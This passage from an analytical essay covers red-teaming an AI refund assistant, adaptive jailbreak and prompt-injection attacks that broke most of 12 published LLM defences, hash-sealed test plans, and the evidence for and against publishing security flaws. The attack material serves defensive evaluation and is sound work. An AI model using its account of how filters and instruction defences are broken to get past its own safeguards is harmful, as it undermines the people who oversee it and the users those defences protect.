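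The team needs the "before" figure for both groups. If the held-out attacks had started at 31%, the fix would have done nothing for them, and if they had started at 80%, it would have done a great deal. The team also needs enough attacks to distinguish a real fall from chance. With 100 held-out attacks on the old version and a different 100 on the new one, chance alone would produce a fall of at least nine points about one time in ten. With 400 on each version, that would happen less than one time in 200.

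How the red team divides its attacks between those it shows the developers and those it holds back matters just as much. Suppose it has written ten variants of each of 20 methods. If it splits the 200 attacks at random into two equal sets, nearly every method will appear in both. Developers who have learned to spot one variant will probably catch the others, so the system will probably score better on the held-out attacks than it would against unfamiliar methods. Holding back ten whole methods is a harder and better test, because a real attacker may use a method nobody anticipated.

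Held-out attacks also become less useful with reuse. If the owner reports the held-out score after each repair and the developer keeps the version that scores best, the developer is fitting the system to those attacks without reading them. After a few rounds, the team needs new attacks.

ARC Evals, a group that measures what AI models can do and has since become METR, gave similar advice about testing capabilities. Under its guidelines, evaluators improve a model's performance on one set of tasks and then score it on another. A much higher score on the first set may be a sign of overfitting. The group described the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. They concern tasks rather than attacks, but the same logic applies.

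### When the attacker knows the defence

Attackers, like defenders, can have inside information. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), many people who build defences for language models have tested them against weak attacks. Some reused a fixed list of old attacks, and others ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried hard to break each of 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that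 the model reads, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user.

For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power and let it adapt after failed attempts. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. They checked successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the judge.

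Most of the 12 defences had originally reported success rates near zero for the attacker. Against adaptive attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of them:

| Kind of defence | Fixed or earlier attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model (two defences) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (one defence) | 2% | 96% |
| Separate filters (four defences) | – | above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

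The second set of attacks was much stronger than the first as well as new to the defence, so the whole gap between 2% and 96% should not be put down to overfitting. To separate the two causes, a team would also need new attacks that were only as strong as the first set.

One defence gives a rough idea of how much inside information helps an attacker. It relied on attackers not knowing about a second check. Even without any information about the check, an automated search beat the defence 76% of the time. With full knowledge of it, the search succeeded 95% of the time, an increase of 19 percentage points. This result comes from one defence on one model, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere.

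On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time, even though they had little information about what they were attacking. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, so the result describes the contestants as a group. A typical contestant may have done much worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how difficult that would be. Their figures describe a well-funded attacker who has time to adapt. Unsophisticated attackers are unlikely to reach a 90% success rate, and the researchers themselves think that filters are useful against them. The UK AI Security Institute's later success against Anthropic's classifiers also suggests that attackers with enough resources and time can break such defences.

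The researchers conclude that companies should give human red teams the details of any defence in the system. This makes sense outside AI too, because a red team has weeks, while a determined attacker may have years to work out the same details or bribe someone for them. The bank tests already save testers time in a similar way. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test what lies beyond it. The report then has to state what help the testers had, or readers will think that an outsider could have done the same unaided.

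Giving the resulting attacks to the defender as training examples would bring back the overfitting problem, and Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target. In research on image classifiers, training on a fixed collection of attacks did not give lasting protection, but training that generated fresh attacks at every step did produce some real robustness, at least against the kinds of attack it generated. If a red team wants to help the defender prepare, a way to generate new attacks is likely to be more useful than a list of old ones.

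### Sealing the plan

The refund team can share the threat model and the success criterion with its engineer, because an engineer who strengthens the assistant against every attacker the threat model describes is doing what the owner wants. The team should withhold the list of attacks at least until the test is over.

The engineer can fairly object that the testers could rewrite a secret plan after the test. Registering the plan privately would prevent this if both sides trust the registry. The testers can also use a cryptographic hash to prove that they haven't changed the plan, without showing it to anybody.

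A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. The procedure takes six steps:

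1. The team finishes the plan, including the attacks, the version of the system and the rule for counting attempts, and saves it as a single file.
2. A computer generates a random value, *r*, of 256 bits, and the team puts it at the start of the file.
3. The team calculates *h* = SHA-256(*r* followed by the plan).
4. It sends *h* to the owner and posts it somewhere public that records the date. The file itself stays secret.
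5. The team runs the test.
6. It hands over the file, and anyone who has it can recalculate the hash and compare it with *h*.

The random value *r* stops people from guessing the plan. Suppose the engineer knows the template and that the team has picked five methods from a familiar list of 50, which can be done in only 2,118,760 ways. Without *r*, an ordinary laptop could hash every possible plan and find the match in seconds. With *r*, each plan has 2^256 possible versions, which is too many for any computer to try.

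The team must keep the exact file. Opening it in a word processor and saving it again can make invisible changes that alter the hash, which would make an honest team look dishonest.

A matching hash proves that the file existed when the team published *h* and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the plan was good or that the team followed it. A plan such as "testers will try a variety of methods" is too vague for the team to violate. The logs have to show what the testers did, and the owner's record of when they got access has to show that they hadn't run the attacks before sealing the plan.

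The team could also cheat by sealing 20 different plans and later opening the one that suits the results. The owner can prevent this by accepting only one hash per test, before the test starts. If the results embarrass the team, it could avoid opening the file by claiming to have lost *r*, so a third party should hold a copy. The hash also doesn't stop a tester from describing the attacks to the engineer.

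The bank rules allow changes to the plan if the control team and the authority's test managers approve them. A team with a sealed plan can also revise it by publishing a new hash for each revision and keeping all the old files. An adaptive attacker cannot know every prompt in advance, so the team should not try to list them all. It can seal its starting methods, its budget, and its rules for switching to other methods.

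If the team hashes the whole plan at once, it must later reveal all of it or none of it. If some of the attacks are dangerous, the team can hash each one separately, with its own random value, and publish all the hashes before the test. Afterwards it can reveal one attack to the engineer who has to repair the fault and keep the others secret.

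## Whether keeping an attack secret protects anyone

After the refund test, the team has a file of attacks, some of which worked. It can show them only to the engineer, or it can publish them. If it keeps them secret, it is relying on no cheat thinking of the same attacks before the engineer has repaired the assistant. Publishing gives the attacks to every cheat who reads the report, but it also warns other shops whose assistants may have the same fault.

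The case for publication depends on four premises:

1. Attackers would find the weakness anyway, so secrecy gains little.
2. Publicity makes the owner repair the weakness sooner.
3. The repair arrives before attackers can do much harm with what they have read.
4. Published attacks teach people to build better defences in general, including for systems that nobody has attacked yet.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. Someone who accepts only the fourth could wait until the repair is finished and then publish everything.

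### The argument for publishing

The best-known case for publication is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argues that attackers are good at finding secret flaws, and that software companies have little reason of their own to repair them. A flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem, and users have to make that problem worse to get a repair.

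Schneier supports this with history. At first, researchers sent the details of flaws to companies privately, and the companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and the companies called the flaws theoretical. Companies began to make repairs only when researchers published everything. Schneier thinks warning the company first is a good idea, but only because the researcher can still threaten to publish.

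His explanation of why a company would leave a secret flaw unfixed is plausible, but it includes no figures. A company that pays for reports of flaws today may also behave differently from one that threatened researchers in the 1990s.

In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), Schneier says supporters of secrecy have to assume that attackers do no research of their own, that nobody else will find the flaw, and that the information won't leak. He rejects all three assumptions. He also praises a Dutch court for ruling that the damage to the chip maker NXP came from making and selling a faulty chip, not from researchers publishing an article about it. The ruling settles who was to blame, but not whether people carrying the chip were safer after the article came out, since nobody can send a software patch to a card already in use.

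The clearest argument for the fourth premise comes from someone who builds defences. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, favours publishing working exploits in nearly all cases, once the maker has had notice and reasonable time to patch. The writer says that he and many other defenders lack the skill to write an exploit from a description of the flaw. With a published exploit, they can check whether a system is still vulnerable, although a failed exploit doesn't prove that the flaw is gone. By comparing several exploits, they can also see which parts of a system are fragile and put barriers around them. Defenders get both benefits even if the exploit is published months later, so the argument supports publishing eventually but gives little reason to publish immediately.

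### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

Supporters of openness often appeal to a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. He wrote that a good military cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, so that only the key has to stay secret. An army that loses a key can issue a new one the same day, but replacing every cipher machine and retraining everyone who uses one could take years.

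Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should aim for a system that outsiders can study in full without learning anything that helps them attack it. A system with an unfixed flaw already fails that standard, and learning about the flaw does help attackers. The principle is no guide to when, or whether, the owner should announce the flaw.

Anyone who knows about an unfixed flaw can use it like a key to get in, but the flaw is the same in every copy of the system and the owner can't change it overnight. Kerckhoffs would have called that a bad secret to depend on, which is a good reason to fix the flaw quickly. The shop could safely publish how its assistant checks receipts if the check is sound. If testers have found a forgery that passes the check, the shop can keep it secret without violating Kerckhoffs's principle.

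### The argument for secrecy

In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the routine publication of flaws "information anarchy". According to *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001), he argued that everyone would be much safer if researchers kept the details to themselves and stopped arming hackers. Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, took the even harsher view that disclosure was a marketing ploy that had produced a grey market in exploits, according to *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (smcalearney, 2007).

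Eric Rescorla made the strongest case for secrecy in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), because he put numbers on it. He considers a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw and can report it or say nothing. If the researcher reports it, the maker announces the flaw and releases a fix on the same day. Many users are slow to install the fix, so attackers break into their machines, causing total damage of *C*pub. If the researcher says nothing and nobody else finds the flaw, there is no damage. If an attacker does find it, private attacks cause damage of *C*priv until somebody notices. The flaw then becomes public, which adds damage of *C*pub.

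Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. Reporting it lowers the expected cost only if

*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If the private attacks do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, reporting the flaw is worthwhile only if *p* is above 80%. This goes further than Culp's argument because it casts doubt even on telling the maker, if the maker will then announce the flaw to everyone.

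Rescorla had no direct measurements of *p*, so he inferred it. He reasoned that researchers would find fewer flaws in a product as it aged if they were using them up, and that if discoveries didn't decline, there must be so many flaws that two people would rarely find the same one. Using 1,391 usable records from a public database, he found no significant decline in discoveries for any of the four products he examined (versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux). When he grouped the flaws by the year in which they first appeared in the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

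Rescorla then pooled all the records, which he knew would exaggerate any decline. Even so, the fitted curve implies that it takes about 2.8 years to find half of the flaws. (He gives about 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.) At that speed, silence at least postpones the harm. Economists usually count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the postponed harm counts for 89% of its full value, and at 12% it counts for 66%. For disclosure to be worthwhile, discovery by an attacker would therefore have to do 12% to 52% more harm than an announcement with a fix, and Rescorla thought this unlikely.

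The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people find flaws in random order. If researchers and attackers use the same tools and look in the same places, they will often find the same flaws, even in a product with a vast number of others. Rescorla accepted that this might happen with obvious flaws. He also limited his conclusion to routine flaws of familiar kinds, and said that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. He expected disclosure to look better if more users installed fixes automatically, because *C*pub would fall.

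Peter Swire, a law professor, tried to work out when each side is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little | Public domain | Open source |
| Attackers gain a lot | Military | Information sharing |

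In the open-source case, disclosure tells attackers little that they couldn't find out for themselves, and it lets many outside programmers help fix the flaws. In the military case, it shows attackers where the defences are weak, while the army already has officers who can order repairs. Information sharing is the hard case, because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot.

Swire also explains that secrecy often protects computer systems less than it protects a military base, because attackers can keep trying. A hidden trap works well against the first assault on a base, and the attacker may get only one. But anyone can buy a copy of a popular program, attack it a thousand times at home and learn from every failure. The American nuclear plants are close to the military case. Anyone with an account can talk to the refund assistant, so secrecy will protect it less.

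The Shostack + Friends Blog (2004) objected to Swire's description of the open-source position as the claim that attackers already know everything relevant about a system. It argued that attackers need only know enough, and that they can learn it in an underground market that most defenders never see. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it still depends on how often attackers know a particular flaw, which only evidence can settle.

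### An illustration in days

A simple model shows how much depends on that frequency. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the owner keeps a flaw secret for *T* days and then repairs it. On each day there is a small chance, λ, that an attacker finds it. By day *t*, the chance that an attacker has it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Adding up that chance over all *T* days gives the expected number of days on which an attacker can use the flaw:

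*T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ

If the team publishes the flaw at once, attackers need some time to build an exploit and the owner needs some time to make the repair. The exposure is the repair time minus the time to build the exploit. Let the secret last 90 days, and suppose that publicity would get the flaw repaired in 20 days and that attackers would need two days for an exploit. Publication then costs 18 days of exposure. Secrecy costs the following:

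| Daily chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Chance within 90 days | Expected days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 8.6% | 3.9 |
| 0.5% | 36% | 17.5 |
| 1% | 59% | 31 |

The two policies break even if attackers have just over a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw each day. On these numbers, the owner would prefer publication only if they believed attackers had at least a 37% chance of finding it within three months.

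Among other simplifications, the model treats every day of exposure as equally harmful, although one attacker with a private exploit will usually do less damage than everyone who can read a public report. If each day after publication does five times as much harm as a day before it, publication does as much harm as 90 days of secrecy. That is the most harm secrecy could ever do, so publication would never be the better choice.

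Another assumption in the model is that publicity cuts the repair time from 90 days to 20. If the owner would have taken 20 days anyway, secrecy leaves the system exposed for an average of only 1.9 days, even when the daily chance is 1%, compared with 18 days after publication. The case for secrecy is therefore strong when the owner repairs flaws promptly, but weak when the owner ignores private reports.

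However, the model assumes that no attacker knows of the flaw on the first day. If there is a one in five chance that one already does, the two policies give about the same result, a little over 18 days each, even at the lowest daily chance in the table. The model also leaves out two benefits of publication. Users can protect themselves before the repair, for example by switching off the faulty feature, and builders of other systems can learn from what is published. It also leaves out users who install the repair late and flaws that nobody knows how to repair.

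### How often two people found the same flaw

Researchers can't watch attackers find flaws, but they can count rediscoveries, where two different parties report the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) did this for four pieces of software, counting the maker as a party if it reported the flaw. They used only serious flaws, except for OpenSSL, an encryption library, where they also included medium ones.

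| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. Both figures are well below the 37% at which publication breaks even in the illustration. If everyone who rediscovered a flaw were an attacker, keeping flaws secret for 90 days would expose users for an average of about 4 days per flaw at Chrome's rate and about 9 at Android's.

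Those estimates are a little too low, because the model spreads discoveries evenly over time and the real ones came early. If the daily chance of rediscovery were constant, a rate of 9.5% at three months would mean about 3% at one month, but the Chrome figure was already 6.9% by then. Evidently some flaws are easy to find and are soon found by a second person, while most are not. Using the published rates at one month and three months raises the estimated harm from secrecy to roughly 6 days for Chrome and 12 for Android, which is still less than 18.

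The measured rates could be wrong in either direction. Unreported finds make them too low, because attackers don't report the flaws they find and researchers have no reason to report one after the patch is out. Poor record-keeping lowers them further. In 2014 two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. However, the first finder's public work may have led some second finders to the same part of the program, and most people who report flaws are not attackers.

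Schneier, a co-author of the study, had argued for years that attackers find flaws anyway, so he and his colleagues deserve credit for publishing their data and correcting it downwards. After the July version came out, they found that some of the Chrome "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's own testing software or repeat reports from one person. Removing such cases lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. In the July abstract, Herr and colleagues had also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the maker knows about them) detected each year might be rediscoveries of flaws that the US government was keeping secret. The October revision drops this estimate because nobody outside the government knows what sort of flaws the government holds.

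*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart published the same year, reported a much lower figure. It used data on 207 flaws from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. Other people found and published an average of 5.76% of these flaws over a year, and less than 1% over 90 days. In the illustration, that would put the loss from a 90-day secret at less than half a day. RAND's press release, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), gives an average life of 6.9 years for such flaws and their exploits.

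Herr and colleagues object that RAND's data are secret and that only about 127 of the 207 flaws had accurate dates. But both studies can be right, because they counted different things. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had chosen to report, many of them easy to find, while Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection whose owners wanted flaws that would stay secret and useful. A red team that spends two weeks on a product will mostly find flaws like the reported ones. A team that spends six months building one elaborate attack may have something closer to those in the private collection, and can expect it to stay secret for longer.

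A low rate of rediscovery doesn't settle the argument about secrecy either. Ablon, Herr and colleagues drew opposite lessons from the RAND figures in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, their slides for a joint panel in 2017. One lesson is Rescorla's point that if flaws are so plentiful that people rarely find the same one, removing one protects users only modestly. The other is that even a small chance of someone else finding a sufficiently dangerous flaw may be too much.

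### Duplicate reports in 2026

All those figures date from when people found flaws by reading code or by running programs that feed software random input. In spring 2026, open-source maintainers discussed on a public mailing list whether language models had made the figures obsolete.

Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that someone had found using a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo. During an embargo, the people who know about a flaw agree to keep it secret while they prepare a fix. Another participant agreed that maintainers should treat these flaws as already public. A third, Clemens Lang, said that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the embargo ended.

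Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, added that the Linux kernel's maintainers were getting duplicate bug reports from different groups within a few days, before they could merge a fix. Greg KH is Greg Kroah-Hartman, who barred the University of Minnesota from contributing to the kernel in 2021. Douglas Bagnall (2026) wrote that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

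If attackers found flaws as often as Samba's reporters do, and within 90 days, the illustration's figure for secrecy would be about 16 days, close to the 18 for publication. But Bagnall was estimating from memory and gave no time span, Greg KH did not say what share of the kernel's flaws were reported more than once, and Lang gave no figures.

One participant, ROI AI (2026), disagreed. Writing from a company's sales address, it claimed to have seen little evidence of duplicates. The company had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. A dozen reports in a row without a duplicate would happen less than 1% of the time if a third of that project's flaws had second finders, and about a quarter of the time at Chrome's 2017 rate. The project may not have replied yet, and a company that sells security services has an interest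 in its findings being new. Still, the maintainers who complain about duplicates are probably the ones who get the most.

Bagnall also gave a reason to keep coordinating repairs. Language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. Some projects have nonetheless shortened or dropped their embargoes. ROI AI suggested a more modest use for duplicates, as a sign of what to repair first. Herr and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2017. This approach works whatever a project decides about secrecy.

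### Cheap models on flaws that AI has already found

*HoF-Bench*, a test published in July 2026, provides some of the numbers that the mailing list lacked. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could find 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had already found in eight open-source projects. Each model examined the code for each flaw four times. It succeeded only if it identified the same faulty code, cause, condition for an attack and harm.

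The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%), and the worst found 38. When the models first wrote themselves a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and none of them found 11 others. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63% in PHP and 31% in C, which is used for much of the internet's basic software.

These rates are far higher than any from 2017, but the task was easier. The researchers told each model which files to examine, usually about 900 lines of code in all, while an attacker would have to choose files from the whole project. That may not be much of an obstacle. The best model's four passes cost $128, or about $1.35 per flaw, so an attacker could run the same scan on a thousand groups of files for about $1,350. At the study's average of roughly two reports per target, that would produce about 2,000 reports, most of them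 useless. Checking them would take much longer than the scan, but a patient attacker could do it.

There are other reasons for caution. The flaws were already public, so the models' training data may have included some of them. Another AI model judged the answers, and no human audited its decisions. The researchers disclose that they all worked for or with AISLE, which sells this kind of software and found all 95 flaws.

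The most important limitation is that all 95 flaws were ones an AI system had already found, so it is not surprising that other AI systems could find many of them too. The result is no evidence about flaws that took a human expert months to find, and weak evidence about those that only the most capable models can find. In David and Gervais's test, where the models also had the right files, the best one found only two of its six assigned bugs.

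The first premise is most plausible when the red team found the flaw with a cheap model that anyone can use. The team should then assume that others will find the flaw within weeks, and should press for a quick repair even if it publishes nothing. It could estimate the risk by giving the same files to a few cheap models and checking whether any of them finds the flaw. If none does after repeated tries, a short period of secrecy is more likely to work, although a failed search is weak evidence that others won't find the flaw.

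### Ciphers that failed in public

Publishing an attack does much less harm before people start using the system, as in a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to propose methods of encryption and digital signature that would resist attack by quantum computers. Entrants had to publish their full designs, and anyone could try to break them. NIST accepted 69 entries into the first round in 2017 and narrowed them down over several years.

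Two entries failed late in the contest. Rainbow was one of the last three candidates for digital signatures in February 2022, when Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key from its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, was still under consideration that July, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Both attacks were public from the start. NIST issued its first standards in August 2024, and they included neither Rainbow nor SIKE.

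There was almost no exposure because hardly anyone depended on the losing designs. NIST could choose another candidate instead of waiting for a repair. The contest also followed Kerckhoffs's principle at the stage where it applies most directly, when the designers could still change or abandon the system.

But open scrutiny was slow. The idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011 and the attack relied on a theorem from 1997, yet the cryptographers who studied the design took eleven years to connect the two. A contest that ended in 2021 might have approved SIKE. Google and Cloudflare had already tried it on real internet connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

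## Whether attackers or defenders gain more after publication

Most systems that red teams attack already have users, unlike the ciphers in NIST's contest. For those systems, the argument for publication depends on its second and third premises, that publicity speeds up the repair and that the repair arrives before attackers can do much harm.

Researchers have tested both premises, but by counting different things. Some count published flaws, most of which have no known attacks. Others count working exploits, which may never be used on a victim, and others count actual attacks. Showing that publication caused an attack is harder than counting attacks, because flaws don't become public at random.

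### 2.4 billion alerts

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws whose finders had first privately told the maker or security companies. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack.

After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. But they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

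In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham explain why their study doesn't show whether full or limited disclosure is better. Attackers abandon an attack when it stops working, so if they gave up sooner after full disclosure, defenders had probably put countermeasures in place sooner. On this view, publicity speeds up both attackers and defenders, and the study measures that trade-off.

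The same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage, depending on how many targets are still vulnerable when the attacks arrive. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 attempts follow each kind of disclosure, and that half of the targets are vulnerable in the first month and a tenth later on. If 300 attempts come in the first month after limited disclosure, 220 of the 1,000 succeed. If full disclosure leads to 600 attempts in the first month, 340 succeed. But if full disclosure also speeds up repairs, so that only 30% of targets are vulnerable in the first month and 5% later, 200 succeed.

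The comparison therefore depends on how fast defenders act, which Mitra and Ransbotham inferred from the attackers' behaviour. But attackers might also have moved on because a newer flaw looked more profitable. The people who choose full disclosure may also tend to find different kinds of flaws, or deal with less cooperative makers, and statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers can measure.

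Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when people were reporting many flaws. They suggest that attackers may choose those times because security staff are busy. By that standard, 2026 is a bad time for full disclosure. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

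### How much sooner makers repair

The best evidence for the second premise comes from work by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their colleagues. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from a public database and from CERT, a centre that passes reports of flaws to software makers. It found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

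This supports Schneier's claim that publicity puts pressure on companies, but the effect is smaller than in the previous section's illustration, which assumed that publicity cut the repair time from 90 days to 20. If publicity makes repairs two and a half times as fast, 90 days becomes 36, and attackers who need two days to build an exploit have 34 days to use it. Under secrecy, attackers had an average of 31 days even in the table's worst case, where they had a 1% chance of finding the flaw each day. On these numbers, secrecy is better in every row. Publication would still be better if the maker would otherwise have left the flaw unrepaired for years.

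Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a 2006 study by Arora and colleagues as finding that attacks increase in the short run both when a flaw is disclosed and when a patch is released. A patch can attract attacks because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. So even a maker who says nothing until the patch is ready gives attackers information by releasing it, which puts users who haven't installed the patch at risk.

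The data in both studies come from the 2000s, before most browsers and phones updated themselves. Automatic updates should reduce the harm after a patch comes out, but they can't help before then.

### Exploits that appear before the patch

Publishing a working exploit before a patch exists gives attackers an average head start of 47 days, according to Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020). Kenna, which sold software for deciding which flaws to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied 473 flaws disclosed in 2019 that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that later research by the same two organisations put the advantage at 98 days.

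The Cyentia Institute's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?* plots the spread of each exploit from the first organisation that detected it to the last. On average, this spread came 47 days earlier when the exploit was published before the patch. The 98-day figure is how long attackers were using the exploit against more machines than defenders were fixing.

Neither figure shows how much of the advantage publication caused. Kenna Security notes that researchers sometimes publish because a maker has ignored them. Those makers would probably have been slow to fix the flaw anyway, so attackers would have done well even if the exploit had stayed private. The 2020 study also included only flaws that attackers had exploited, so it can't show whether publication makes an attack more likely. Many of the attacks were rare, and only 6% of the exploits published before a patch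 were detected by more than 1% of organisations.

The Cyentia Institute also raised the possibility that early publication leads to earlier detection of attacks rather than earlier attacks. Defenders use published exploits to write the rules their software uses to recognise attacks. If attackers were already using the flaw, those rules would reveal attacks that had gone unnoticed. Mitra and Ransbotham's alerts could have the same problem.

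In the later research, the two organisations reported little evidence that publishing exploits led to earlier detection. Kenna's chief technology officer went too far in saying the work "should remove any doubt" that the practice harms defenders. One headline result was that attackers used flaws with both a public exploit and known attacks 15 times as often as other flaws. But exploit writers and attackers both prefer widespread, powerful flaws, which could explain some of the difference. Kenna also had a commercial interest in the result, because its software looks more useful when exploitation seems urgent.

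The evidence on defenders is a more serious problem for the second premise. In the 2020 study, security teams took longer to fix flaws whose exploits had come out first, even counting from the release of the patch. The later research also found no sign that publishing exploits made defenders act faster. Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that it did, but both findings could be right, because a firm can use a published exploit to block attacks at the edge of its network, which would make attackers give up, and still take months to patch the machines inside.

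None of this undermines the Linz security blogger's case for publishing exploits, because he wanted makers to have time to patch first. Withholding exploits would also leave many attacks unaffected, since about two thirds of the exploitation that the later research observed inside companies had no known public exploit code.

### More flaws and about as many early attacks

The number of published flaws grew rapidly in 2026, partly because AI models were finding so many, but attacks grew more slowly. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, found that 45% more flaws were published in the first half of the year than in the previous six months. The number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495, which suggests that attackers don't exploit a fixed share of published flaws.

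Garrity also identified 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which he says roughly matches the rate for all flaws. But the overall rate of 1.4% was calculated by dividing the 495 exploited flaws by the number published in the same half-year, and 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Without those, the overall rate would be about 1%. Fourteen cases are also too few for a precise comparison. The true rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers could be exploiting them somewhat less often than other flaws or about twice as often.

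Many of those flaws had also become public only recently. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the largest programmes for finding flaws with AI began in April and May, so the half-year covers only their first weeks.

Garrity's other widely reported figure is the median time from publication to the first known exploitation, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) mistakenly reports that half of all flaws are exploited within 80 days. The median covers only the 495 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

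The breakdown by age in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows what changed. Its chart also includes an unlabelled set of 884 flaws whose proportions match the company's figures for 2025. The percentages here are calculated from the counts.

| First known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
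| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication was 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median therefore fell entirely because fewer of the flaws first exploited after that month were very old. This could happen even if attackers worked no faster, because when the number of new flaws jumps, young flaws make up a larger share of those available to attack.

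One change does bear on the third premise. In six months, attackers began exploiting 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. These are the cases in which attackers are most likely to have learned of the flaw from its publication. The rate nearly doubled, which is more than the growth in published flaws would explain. The counts are small, though, so it would be worth checking whether the pattern continues.

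A larger study, the preprint *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 300,000 records of flaws from the past decade and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix and the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably.

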